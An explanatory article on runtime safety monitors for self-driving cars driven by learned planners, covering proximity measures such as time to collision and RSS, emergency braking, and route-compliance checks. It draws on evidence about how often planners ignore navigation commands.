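# Intent-aware and proximity-based safety monitors for self-driving cars with learned planners

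## What does a safety monitor check in a car driven by a learned planner?

A learned planner is a neural network that takes in sensor data, a self-driving car's recent motion and a navigation input, and outputs a planned trajectory. The trajectory is a timed series of future positions, usually covering several seconds. A safety monitor is a separate component that checks the driving system while it runs. If the check fails, the monitor raises an alarm or triggers a simpler fallback behaviour, such as braking, lane following or stopping.

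A proximity monitor checks how close the car comes, in space or in time, to other road users and obstacles. An intent monitor checks whether the planned trajectory does what the car should be doing, such as turning left where the route turns left. A plan can pass the first check and fail the second if it keeps the car well clear of everything around it but takes the wrong road.

### From camera images to a planned trajectory

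Older self-driving software used separate modules to detect objects, predict their movement, and plan, with interfaces that engineers designed by hand. End-to-end systems go from sensor data to motion through networks that learn the whole task together. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which researchers can download, are one example. They are vision-language-action models (VLAs), planners that output driving actions and are built on a model that handles both images and text.

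According to its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) takes images from four cameras over the last 0.4 seconds, sixteen past positions of the car, and text, which can include navigation guidance. It outputs written reasoning and the car's next 64 positions, a tenth of a second apart, covering 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), which is about three times as large, also outputs 64 positions and can add "meta-actions", which are text labels for manoeuvres.

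In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) traced how the first Alpamayo model turns input into output. A language network writes the reasoning piece by piece. A second network then starts from a random sequence of accelerations and steering curvatures and corrects it in ten steps, using the scene and the reasoning as context. A simple formula for vehicle motion converts the result into positions on the road.

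The planner replaces each 6.4-second trajectory with a new one, based on fresh images, before the car has driven it to the end. How soon depends on the computer. NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests, enough for about ten plans a second if each run starts as soon as the last one ends. Jeon and colleagues measured about a quarter of a second on a desktop machine for preparing the inputs alone. At 50 km/h, a car covers 1.4 metres in 99 milliseconds and 3.5 metres in a quarter of a second. A monitor that checks every plan has to keep up with the planner.

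### Why testing before release is not enough

Even thousands of hours of driving in simulation and on the road before release don't establish that a learned planner is safe, for several reasons.

A learned planner gets its behaviour from training examples, so there is no code or specification of that behaviour for a reviewer to inspect. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) argues that conventional software engineering is therefore inadequate for such components. It adds that reliable components do not guarantee a safe system, since some accidents come from the way sound components interact. Training data are also scarcest for the most dangerous situations. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* describes end-to-end planners as fragile in rare, safety-critical situations.

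The Alpamayo planner also starts each trajectory from random numbers, so a tester who replays the same scene may see a different path. Koopman and Wagner (2016) warned in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that test results can be practically impossible to reproduce in a real system when the planning algorithm generates candidate solutions at random and keeps the best.

A safety monitor has to judge whether the particular plan the car is about to carry out, such as at the next junction, is safe. Testing can't do this because it only measures how often the planner fails in the scenes the testers chose.

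### Planner, monitor and fallback

Sharifi and colleagues define a runtime safety monitor as a component that observes the system, its surroundings, and the inputs and outputs of a part that cannot be fully trusted. The monitor uses these observations to predict whether the outputs may lead the system to violate a safety requirement. If so, it raises a warning, and the system switches to a less efficient but trustworthy component or makes an emergency stop.

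The definition concerns the consequences of errors, and many errors have no consequences. Their example is a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance from it. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about cars that miss objects. Missing a parked vehicle far from the planned path does not matter, but missing a pedestrian on the path does. A car that made a fail-safe manoeuvre for every detected error would make little progress.

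The arrangement is older than learned driving. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described it for factories, under the name Simplex. Plants were keeping outdated control software because a faulty update could halt production. Simplex lets a plant run a new controller while a trusted one stands by. It divides the plant's possible conditions into operational states, mishap states (damage or injury) and the hazardous states between them, so that the system can intervene before a mishap. Sha and his colleagues invited audiences to put arbitrary bugs into a program that was balancing an upside-down pendulum, and reported that the bugs could not make the balancing worse.

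Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the logic with a sorting example in which engineers can prove a slow program correct but not a fast one. They run the fast program, check in a single pass that its output is in order, and use the slow one if the output is wrong or late. This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. With a controller, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct, so Sha uses a weaker test: the system rejects any command that might lead to instability. He cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should stay within the range that a simpler controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, can stabilise.

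Koopman and Wagner brought the idea to self-driving cars as a "monitor/actuator pair". The "actuator" here is the complex driving software, not a motor or a brake. In their slides, it is the machine-learning part, which usually works but might sometimes be unsafe. The monitor is the simpler safety function beside it. Koopman and Wagner concede that certifying the complex software is still hard, but argue that this architecture makes it possible to use existing software-safety methods.

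A pendulum obeys known equations, so an engineer can calculate how far it may lean before the trusted controller can no longer bring it back upright. The safe region for a car depends on what other drivers do next, so its monitor has to work with predictions.

A monitor built strictly on the Simplex pattern also allows a wrong turn as long as nothing is in the way. Sha and colleagues separate safety specifications, which rule out mishaps, from performance specifications, which include how closely a plant follows its set points. In a car, following the route would count as performance. Intent monitors try to cover this omission.

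### Whose intent?

The word "intent" has at least four meanings in work on self-driving cars.

Intent can mean the route, which is the sequence of roads the navigation system has chosen, or the navigation command, a short instruction such as "turn left" that the system derives from the route and passes to the planner. The command holds less information than the route. If two roads leave a junction to the left, "turn left" fits both. Both the route and the command come from outside the planner, and an intent monitor that uses either as its reference is a route check. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a broader monitor of this kind, which tests whether a command is safe and whether the car can still complete its mission.

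Intent can also mean the manoeuvre described in the planner's text output. A VLA may output a plan to yield to a pedestrian and then turn left, and a reasoning check tests whether the trajectory does so. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies this comparison as a runtime monitor. The comparison is difficult partly because the text usually refers to the scene ("stop behind the van"), while the trajectory is only a list of coordinates.

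Finally, "intent" can refer to what other road users intend to do, such as whether an oncoming car will go straight on or a person at the kerb will step out. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way when it explains that planners predict several possible paths for each nearby vehicle because other drivers' intentions are unpredictable. Older papers often use "intent-aware" in this sense. A monitor that estimates other people's intentions to predict a collision is still a proximity monitor, but its predictions are better. From here on, "intent" means the car's own intent.

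The car's route and the planner's stated manoeuvre can conflict. For example, the route may turn left while the planner writes "left road blocked, turning right" and the trajectory turns right. Checking the trajectory against the route raises an alarm, but checking it against the planner's stated reasoning does not. If the planner instead writes "turning left" and the trajectory still turns right, both checks raise an alarm.

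### Four plans at one junction

Suppose a car's route turns left at a junction in a country that drives on the right. The car has two monitors. The first is a crude proximity monitor, which follows the planned trajectory, assumes that other vehicles hold their speed and direction, and raises an alarm if the car would come within two metres of one. A proximity test that uses the planned trajectory instead of the car's present position and speed is called a plan-collision check. The second monitor is a route check, which tests whether the trajectory enters the road on the route.

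| Plan | Proximity monitor | Route check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Turn left correctly, 1.5 metres from a waiting car | False alarm | No alarm |
| 2. Turn left into the path of an oncoming car | Alarm | No alarm |
| 3. Turn right into an empty road | No alarm | Alarm |
| 4. Turn left into an empty road closed for works | No alarm | No alarm |

Plan 1 is ordinary town driving, so the two-metre rule is at fault. An engineer could lower the threshold to one metre, or make it depend on speed and direction, but a looser rule may also pass a plan that really is too close.

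Plan 2 follows the route exactly, and the route check has no information about traffic, so making that check more accurate would not help.

Measuring closeness better can prevent the false alarm in Plan 1, but no refinement of the distance rule would flag the wrong turn in Plan 3, because no vehicle is near. This is the basic argument for an intent monitor.

Plan 4 passes both checks. Suppose a sign at the entrance marks the road as closed and the first trench is 60 metres in. At 20 km/h, a 6.4-second trajectory covers about 36 metres, so it ends before the trench. The navigation map is older than the roadworks and still shows the road as open. A reasoning check would help only if the planner had detected the sign and written that the road was closed, but still output a left turn. If the planner missed the sign, its text and trajectory would be consistent but both wrong. Catching this plan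 requires another source of information, such as a separate sign reader or a current map of closures.

If the car reacts to an alarm from either monitor, it avoids the collision in Plan 2 and the wrong turn in Plan 3, but it still reacts to the false alarm in Plan 1 and still drives into the roadworks. Requiring alarms from both monitors would stop none of the four plans.

### Counting hits and false alarms

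Three terms describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of unsafe plans for which the monitor raises an alarm. Precision is the share of its alarms that are for unsafe plans. A false alarm is an alarm for a safe plan.

Suppose a planner produces 1,000 plans, and 20 are unsafe. The monitor raises 50 alarms, 15 of them on unsafe plans. Its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and its precision is 15 out of 50, or 30%. The other 35 alarms are false, so the monitor wrongly flags 3.6% of the 980 safe plans.

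In a calmer setting, where only 20 plans in 10,000 are unsafe, the same monitor still has 75% recall. But it also flags 3.6% of the 9,980 safe plans, which is about 356 false alarms, so its precision drops to 4%. Precision depends on how common unsafe plans are in the test, so a figure from a collection of near-crashes is a poor guide to precision on an ordinary commute.

Published results show both problems. Xiong and colleagues built a monitor that predicts collisions from the internal signals of end-to-end planners. When it was set to catch half of all collisions, 45.6% of its warnings were correct on nuScenes, a set of recorded real-world drives, and 67.5% were correct in a simulator of dangerous scenarios. Collisions were more frequent in the simulator, which may explain part of the gap.

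SPARQ, the monitor that Chakraborty and colleagues trained to score plans and propose safer ones, had a false-positive rate of 8.1% and a false-negative rate of 8.5%. Those rates are respectable for a classifier, but if a car replanned ten times a second, false alarms on 8.1% of safe plans would come to nearly one every second. The alarms would probably cluster, since successive plans resemble each other, and the rate on the road could differ because the test scenes contained simulated perception failures that don't occur at the same rate in ordinary traffic. Even so, passengers would not accept a car that braked on every such alarm.

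All these figures depend on an agreed list of unsafe plans, and no such list exists for intent monitors. If the empty road in Plan 3 is open to traffic, the wrong turn only delays the car by a few minutes and the route check's alarm is, strictly, a false alarm, but if the car is entering a one-way street from the wrong end, the same alarm is correct. SPARQ's scores are based on a ranking of seven driving rules, in which avoiding collisions comes first and staying near the planned route comes sixth. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, by contrast, rejects a command if it endangers either the vehicle or the mission. A recall figure for a route check therefore means little without a statement of whether a harmless wrong turn counts as unsafe.

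## How does a monitor judge danger from distance and time, and what does it miss?

The two-metre rule in the junction example ignores speed. Two metres is a comfortable distance from a parked car at walking pace, but far too little behind a lorry on a motorway. Practical proximity monitors therefore combine distance with speed, and the simplest convert the two into a time.

### Time to collision and time headway

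Time to collision is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 30 metres behind a car travelling at 10 metres per second, has a time to collision of three seconds. Hayward introduced the measure in 1972, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) explains that the measure is appealing because it reflects both distance and speed, and something far away but fast can be more dangerous than something close but still.

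If the gap is not closing, the time to collision is infinite. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, defines the measure more generally as the time until two road users collide on their predicted paths, or infinity if those paths never meet. Its accuracy therefore depends on the prediction. According to the review, the measure is useful when one car follows another, but much less valid at junctions. For example, if a car is approaching a left turn and the monitor predicts that it will go straight, its predicted path never crosses that of the oncoming traffic, and the time to collision stays infinite until the car starts to turn.

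Time headway is the gap divided by the car's own speed, which is the time the car needs to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now. The calculation doesn't use the other vehicle's speed. Authorities in several countries base recommendations and fines on headway. A common rule of thumb is two seconds.

Suppose one car follows another at a distance of 15 metres, both driving at 20 metres per second. Their speeds are equal, so the time to collision is infinite and a monitor that relies on it raises no alarm. But the headway is 0.75 seconds, well below the two seconds that a 40-metre gap would give.

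Suppose the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the following car can brake just as hard. Each needs 25 metres to stop, so the following car can travel at most 15 metres before it starts to brake. At 20 metres per second, that takes 0.75 seconds. With equal speeds and equal brakes, the headway is the reaction time available. The time to collision drops below two seconds only after 0.78 seconds, so a monitor with a two-second threshold would act slightly too late, even if the car's brakes worked instantly.

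### A safe following distance from physics

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces the rule of thumb with a calculation. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. They start from a worst case in which the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The following car accelerates throughout its response time, and then brakes only as hard as its guaranteed minimum. The smallest safe gap is

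$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration. The rear car's minimum braking is b_min, and the front car's maximum braking is b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

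If the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at the minimum rate of 4 m/s², it covers 10.4 metres before braking and 57.8 metres while braking. The front car, braking at the maximum rate of 8 m/s², stops in 25 metres. The required gap is therefore about 43 metres, almost three times the actual gap.

| Measure | Result for two cars at 20 m/s, 15 m apart | Alarm? |
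|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Infinite | No |
| Time headway, two-second rule | 0.75 seconds | Yes |
| RSS | About 43 metres required | Yes |

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must, after its response time, brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. A collision can only happen after the gap has become unsafe, and from that moment the required braking is enough to prevent it. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, but it can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car hemmed in on a busy motorway can't stop others from hitting it.

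The required gap depends heavily on how hard each car is assumed to brake. If the rear car could be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap would shrink to about 14 metres and the same 15-metre gap would pass. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) quotes an example set of values with a shorter response time (0.3 seconds) and gentler acceleration (2 m/s²), which gives about 34 metres. If an engineer assumed that the front car might stop instantly, the required gap would be 68 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that traffic could not flow normally on that assumption. They want regulators to set the values.

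No single set of values suits every road, however. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists friction, slope, bends, worn tyres, replacement brakes and even the strength of the other driver's leg as factors that affect the braking terms. The safe distance on an icy hill is so much longer than on a flat, dry road that few people would probably buy a car that always prepared for the worst case. The paper proposes dividing driving conditions into narrow sets, each with its own limits, but the car must then recognise which set it is in.

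Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss a collision because it compares only the places where the two cars stop. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car can brake at only 4 m/s². With the other values unchanged, the formula gives a required distance of zero. But the rear car still gains about 2.4 metres on the front car before its better brakes take effect, so it would hit the front car if the gap were one metre. The original proof assumed that the front car had the stronger brakes. They add a second calculation for the moment when the two cars' speeds are equal.

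RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous only if both the lengthwise and the sideways distance are too short. A car driving alongside in the next lane therefore raises no alarm unless it comes too close sideways, whereas a plain distance rule does not distinguish between the two directions.

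### Keeping an escape route open

The RSS following rule covers only the threat of a car ahead braking, while a reachable-set monitor covers everything the other car could physically do by steering, accelerating or braking.

The obvious method is to calculate every place the other car could reach in the next few seconds and stay out of that area. But the area grows quickly, and the calculation ignores the self-driving car's ability to see what happens and react. Over more than a short period, the method leaves the self-driving car almost nowhere to go.

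*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2019) instead works backwards from all the ways two cars can collide. It calculates every earlier situation from which the other driver could force a collision whatever the self-driving car did. Outside that set, the self-driving car always has an escape manoeuvre. The controller follows the planner's trajectory and checks a stored table of these situations 100 times a second. Near the edge of the set, it allows only commands that don't make the situation worse, which leaves the planner some freedom. A Simplex-style switch would override the planner completely.

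They assume that both cars have the same power, steering and friction limits. The two cars 15 metres apart would then probably count as safe, because a controller that reacts within a hundredth of a second can brake almost as soon as the car in front does. Most of the difference from the 43 metres under RSS comes from the assumptions about brakes and response time.

*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2018) describes the first trials of the method, in which a full-size car had to swap lanes with a virtual car that a person steered with a joystick. When the virtual car swerved towards the real one, a controller without the safety constraint didn't react. A controller that switched fully to avoidance went far outside its lane, while the combined controller made a smaller correction. The car had perfect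 information about the virtual car's position, which a camera would not provide.

Computing the table for one other car and seven variables took about 16 hours on an eight-core desktop computer. The amount of computation rises steeply with each added variable, so a single table for a junction with several cars and pedestrians would be impractical.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is the proximity monitor most drivers know, and the European Union has required it in newly registered cars since July 2024. A typical system brakes when the time to collision falls below a threshold, or when avoiding a collision would require hard braking. The required deceleration is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap.

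The benefit is clearest in rear-end crashes. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026) cites a 2017 evaluation by Cicchino, in which involvement in front-to-rear crashes was 27% lower for cars with a collision warning and 50% lower for cars that also braked automatically. It also cites an earlier simulation in which the systems prevented few crashes but reduced the number of belted drivers with moderate or worse injuries by 29% to 50%, partly by lowering impact speeds. These results concern human drivers, whose errors may differ from a learned planner's.

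Crossing traffic is harder because the danger appears later. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) simulated 925 crash cases with on-board sensors and a one-second threshold, and the brakes prevented 34.3% of the crashes. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested a last-resort brake in simulation. The brake responded to all but 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions with a braking lead car, but to only 26,276 of 34,663 (76%) in crossing traffic, where it also braked needlessly in 1.1% of the harmless cases. The lead-car test included only 18 harmless cases, four of which set off the brake. That is too few to estimate reliably how often the system would brake needlessly in a queue.

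False activations are hard to count on real roads. Once the car or its driver has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) notes that test engineers often rely on human judgement instead. One way to avoid this problem is to let the system decide when to brake without applying the brakes. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) describes a learned braking system that ran this way for its first 10 million kilometres while experts reviewed every decision to brake.

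Emergency braking can also compensate for a learned planner's mistakes. Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, added a rule-based brake to a VLA whose trajectories often failed to slow for slow or stationary cars. The brake has its own object detector, measures the gap along the planned path, and can only slow the car. In closed-loop tests, where the car's actions change what happens next, the number of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from an average of 34 to 11 out of 150. The team tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes, so the improvement could be smaller on new ones.

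Tuning the brake to reduce false alarms also made it miss more collisions. With an early setting, it would have reacted at least a second before 38 of 41 front collisions, but also in 29 of 46 runs where nothing went wrong. Cars parked at the kerb were the main cause of these false alarms, because the detector's box around a parked car sticks out into the lane when the car is seen at an angle. The team trimmed the boxes, narrowed the strip of road that the brake checks and required a stronger reason to brake. The final setting caught 29 of the 41 collisions in time and braked in 19 of 62 incident-free runs. Of the 12 at-fault collisions that remained in the first set of runs, six involved obstacles about two metres to the side, which entered the narrower strip too late or not at all.

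### Measuring how hard it is to escape

All these monitors work from positions and speeds. In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) tested whether the planner's calculations could provide an earlier warning. Their planner was an optimiser, not a learned network. Every 50 milliseconds, it calculated the steering and acceleration for the next 1.1 seconds that would keep the car close to its target speed and position without hitting anyone.

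Solving the problem also produces a number for each safety constraint, called a multiplier, which measures how much easier the driving task would become if the constraint were slightly looser. The multiplier is near zero when the car can easily stay clear of another vehicle and large when it has to brake and swerve hard. The team added the multipliers to get a strain signal and raised an alarm when the signal rose far enough above its starting level.

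Strain can differ even when distance is the same. In each of six pairs of simulated runs, another car cut in with exactly the same motion relative to the self-driving car, but the neighbouring lane was open in one run and blocked in the other. Strain stayed at zero when the lane was open and set off the alarm every time it was blocked. A monitor that measured only the distance to the car cutting in could not have distinguished the two runs in a pair.

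The main experiment compared the strain signal with fifteen distance-based detectors. Twelve predicted how close the car would come to others over different periods. The other three used the rate at which that clearance was shrinking, the time to collision, and the required deceleration. The distance-based group raised an alarm if any of its detectors triggered.

A detector can catch more collisions if it is allowed more false alarms. To compare the strain signal and the distance detectors fairly, the team held both to the same limit. They set the thresholds on 500 training scenarios to catch as many collisions as possible while raising false alarms in at most 10% of harmless ones. The description suggests that this limit applied to each distance detector separately. If so, the fifteen together may have raised more false alarms than the strain signal, which would have given the distance detectors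 an advantage.

The team then ran 2,000 new scenarios in which six other cars crossed the car's path. These produced 309 collisions that braking could have avoided. A warning counted as in time if it came at least a tenth of a second before the last moment when braking would still have prevented the collision.

| Which side warned in time? | Avoidable collisions |
|---|---|
| Distance detectors alone | 18 |
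| Strain signal alone | 85 |
| Both | 128 |
| Neither | 78 |

In total, the distance detectors warned in time of 47% of these collisions, and the strain signal warned in time of 69%. In the 78 cases that both missed, an alarm sounded too late, typically by 0.05 seconds. The team replayed the 85 collisions that only the strain signal had caught, this time braking fully from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided 82 of them. They did not test braking at other moments, so it is unclear how much the timing of the alarm contributed.

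Using both signals would have covered 231 collisions, or 75%. But the team did not retune the combination to the 10% false-alarm budget. If the two signals raise false alarms in different scenarios, a combined monitor could exceed that budget considerably, and stricter thresholds would remove some of the extra coverage.

The experiment simulated a one-tenth-scale car with a nominal speed of 3 metres per second. The other cars kept a constant speed and direction, matching the distance detectors' assumptions exactly, so those detectors might do worse in real traffic. The strain signal needs about a second to build up. In a separate junction test, it gave no warning of cars crossing at more than about 2 metres per second, while the distance detectors warned about four seconds ahead. The ranking also reversed when measurements were delayed, noisy and missing, with the distance detectors alone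 catching 308 collisions and the strain signal alone 181.

A planner such as Alpamayo generates its trajectory with a neural network rather than by solving a constrained optimisation problem, so it has no multipliers for a monitor to read. An engineer could run a separate optimiser alongside it or, as Xiong and colleagues did, train a monitor on the network's internal signals.

### What distance and time leave out

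Every formula above needs a gap to another object, so none of them would flag Plan 3, the wrong turn into an empty road.

In tests by Hiratsuka and colleagues, the car still left the road or strayed more than four metres from the recorded path with the emergency brake active, and these errors accounted for almost two-thirds of the points it lost. The number of scenes in which it left the road was higher with the brake than without it, rising from 22 to 27 in one set of runs and from 23 to 31 in another. This may be partly because runs that would otherwise have ended in a crash now lasted long enough for the car to leave the road.

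A monitor can treat the edge of the road as an obstacle, as Leung and colleagues did with a boundary wall. That would catch some departures from the road, but not a wrong turn into a side street, because the car wouldn't cross a wall.

A monitor also can't measure the distance to an object that the car has failed to detect. If it relies on the planner's own perception, it will miss any pedestrian the planner misses. A separate detector helps, but the one Hiratsuka and his colleagues used detects only people, bicycles and five kinds of motor vehicle or train, so it would miss a fallen tree or a concrete barrier. It also uses only the front camera, and two of the 12 remaining collisions involved vehicles coming from the side or from behind on the left. Two detectors that share a camera can both fail when the sun shines into the lens. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues recommend at least two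 independent sensing systems capable of detecting any given object.

Dense traffic causes the opposite problem by making harmless situations look dangerous. A driver 15 metres behind another car at 72 km/h is too close by the two-second rule and far too close under RSS, yet most such moments end without a crash. If a self-driving car drops back to 43 metres, another car may pull into the gap. A 4.5-metre car in the middle of the gap would leave about 19 metres in front of the self-driving car, which would then have to slow down again.

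Braking for such alarms creates risks too. In the first set of runs with the emergency brake, other vehicles hit the car from behind in 25 scenes, up from 15. The simulator's scoring did not treat these collisions as the car's fault, which favored a setting that brakes readily, and Hiratsuka and his colleagues warn that such braking would be a serious hazard on real roads. Three scenes that the planner had completed with full marks also ended in at-fault collisions once the brake was active, although random variation between runs may explain some of them.

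## How often do learned planners depart from the route they were given?

Plan 3, the wrong turn into an empty road at the junction, justifies a route check only if learned planners actually make such turns. They rarely do on recorded drives when the command matches what the human driver did. Wrong turns appear when researchers change the command or when the planner drives through the junction by itself.

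### Why the usual test hides the problem

Much of the evidence comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recorded drives. The planner receives one recorded moment and a command (left, straight or right), and proposes a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulation then scores that trajectory as follows:

$$\text{PDM} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

NC means causing no collision, DAC means staying on the drivable area, TTC is time to collision and C is comfort. Only EP, ego progress, relates to the route. It measures how far the end of the trajectory reaches along the centreline that the recorded driver followed.

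*Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the command given to Transfuser, a well-known end-to-end planner. The planner scored 84.0 out of 100 with the correct command, 84.4 with no command and 84.7 with random commands.

The command makes so little difference because the planner can usually infer the maneuver from the scene. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,406 NAVSIM samples in which the driver turns. In about half of them, the car is already turning when the sample begins. Where the turn had not yet begun, a planner given no route still planned to turn in 83% of cases.

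### The same junction with a different command

Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) removed this clue in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* by giving planners several commands at the same junction. They searched NAVSIM for moments when the car was within two seconds of a junction with exits in at least two directions, then used the map to build a route for each exit. The result, NavControl, has 14,918 scenes and 34,268 scene-command pairs.

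The navigation compliance measure checks only whether the last point of the trajectory lies in any lane on the commanded route, including parallel lanes. A plan that stops before the junction would presumably pass too, since the approach road is part of every route.

Hydra-MDP, which scores thousands of candidate trajectories and picks the best, followed 69.6% of the commands, and Transfuser followed 67.5%. By contrast, three versions of the team's own planner ended on the route in about 98% of cases or more on NAVSIM's ordinary test.

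The study's summary describes the 30% as a share of alternative commands, but the figure also covers the original ones. The test set had 3,531 commands across 1,512 scenes, with one original command per scene, so 2,019 were alternatives. If Hydra-MDP followed 98% of the original commands, it followed only about 48% of the alternatives.

That figure is not the rate of wrong turns per junction on the road, because an alternative command contradicts what the driver was about to do, with two seconds or less to go. The search also appears to count exits from the whole road rather than from the car's lane. A car in a left-turn lane could therefore receive the command "turn right", and ignoring it might be safer.

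Planners that take instructions in words also often fail to follow them. *Cartender* (2026) tested released models with different instructions in the same scene. The paired success rate was 21.13% for Qwen-Drive, which needed an added instruction interface for the test, and 3.20% for LMDrive. LMDrive's rate was this low even though its trajectories were on average only 0.2 metres from the recorded ones. *Language2Drive* (2026) explains that pairs matter because a planner that always turns left will pass every test that asks for a left turn.

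### Two causes and a remedy

Wu and his colleagues blame the scoring and the data. Under the formula above, an otherwise perfect plan that makes no progress along the route still scores 7/12, or 58 out of 100. In practice, a wrong turn loses fewer points than that, because ego progress gives partial credit to a trajectory that ends near the right centreline. Planners such as Hydra-MDP learn to predict these scores, so they learn little about the difference between a safe trajectory on the right road and a safe one on the wrong road.

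Each scene in the training data has one command, the one the recorded driver carried out. The data never pair the same junction with both "left" and "right", so a planner can learn to drive from the images and ignore the command.

To reduce these departures, Wu and colleagues built NaviHydra, a planner that also learns to predict navigation compliance, and added the NavControl junctions to the training data. No human had driven the alternative routes, so they gave planners that learn by imitation the candidate trajectory that best combined compliance with a high PDM score.

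| Planner | Commands followed without and with the added junctions | PDM score without and with them |
|---|---|---|
| SSR | 62.8% → 70.2% | 68.8 → 61.8 |
| Transfuser | 67.5% → 81.5% | 83.4 → 72.6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 69.6% → 74.8% | 91.4 → 88.3 |
| NaviHydra | 73.9% → 87.6% | 91.4 → 88.0 |

NaviHydra needed both the added junctions and the compliance prediction. A version that did not learn to predict compliance followed only 64.8% of commands, though it seems to have trained on the added junctions.

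Every planner followed more commands, though even the best still failed to follow about one in eight. They also all drove worse. Transfuser's score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 96.7 to 88.8. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower PDM scores to the difficulty of turning, which leaves less room for error than driving straight. A planner that follows more commands attempts more turns, so it may need a proximity monitor more than one that follows fewer.

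### When the planner has to drive the turn itself

Gao and colleagues ran closed-loop tests on 269 ordinary turns of about 90 degrees, because a four-second plan from a recorded position does not show whether a planner can complete a turn. The turns came from three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recorded drives: AlpaSim (57 turns), Odyssey (113) and HUGSIM (99, each from eight slightly different starts). The human driver had made every turn, so the command matched the recorded route.

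The team tested six released planners: UniAD, AutoVLA, DrivoR, WA-JEPA, Alpamayo 1.5 and one the team calls garage. Each turn ran from 20 metres before the junction to 5 metres after it. A planner failed if it left the road, caused a collision, stalled, never reached the junction or did not take the turn. Not taking the turn meant completing less than a third of it or using the wrong exit. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light did not count as a failure. The team excluded turns that ended for unrelated reasons, such as a crash caused by another vehicle.

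The table averages the published results over the six planners and three simulators, with equal weight for each combination.

| Outcome | Average share of turns |
|---|---|
| Passed | 36% |
| Left the road, or hit something beside it | 26% |
| Never reached the junction | 14% |
| Did not take the turn | 10% |
| Stalled | 7% |
| Caused a collision with another vehicle | 6% |

On NAVSIM's turn samples, the four planners with a score there succeeded in 86% to 95% of cases, under a stricter rule.

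The 10% is the closest available estimate of how often a planner misses a turn that a route check should catch. It is probably too low, because a car that leaves the route early may never reach later turns. On Odyssey, the planners never reached 161 turns, 114 of them because the simulator had already ended the drive when the car left the route.

The rate also varies widely between planners. WA-JEPA did not take the turn in 42% of cases on AlpaSim, Alpamayo 1.5 in 6% to 16%, depending on the simulator, and garage in at most 3%. The garage planner receives three points on the route, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead, instead of a one-word command. A version without these points went straight on or turned the wrong way in 39% of its HUGSIM runs.

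WA-JEPA receives the route command but hardly uses it. At T-junctions, changing the command from "left" to "right" moved the end of its planned path by less than one degree, compared with about 80 degrees for UniAD and AutoVLA.

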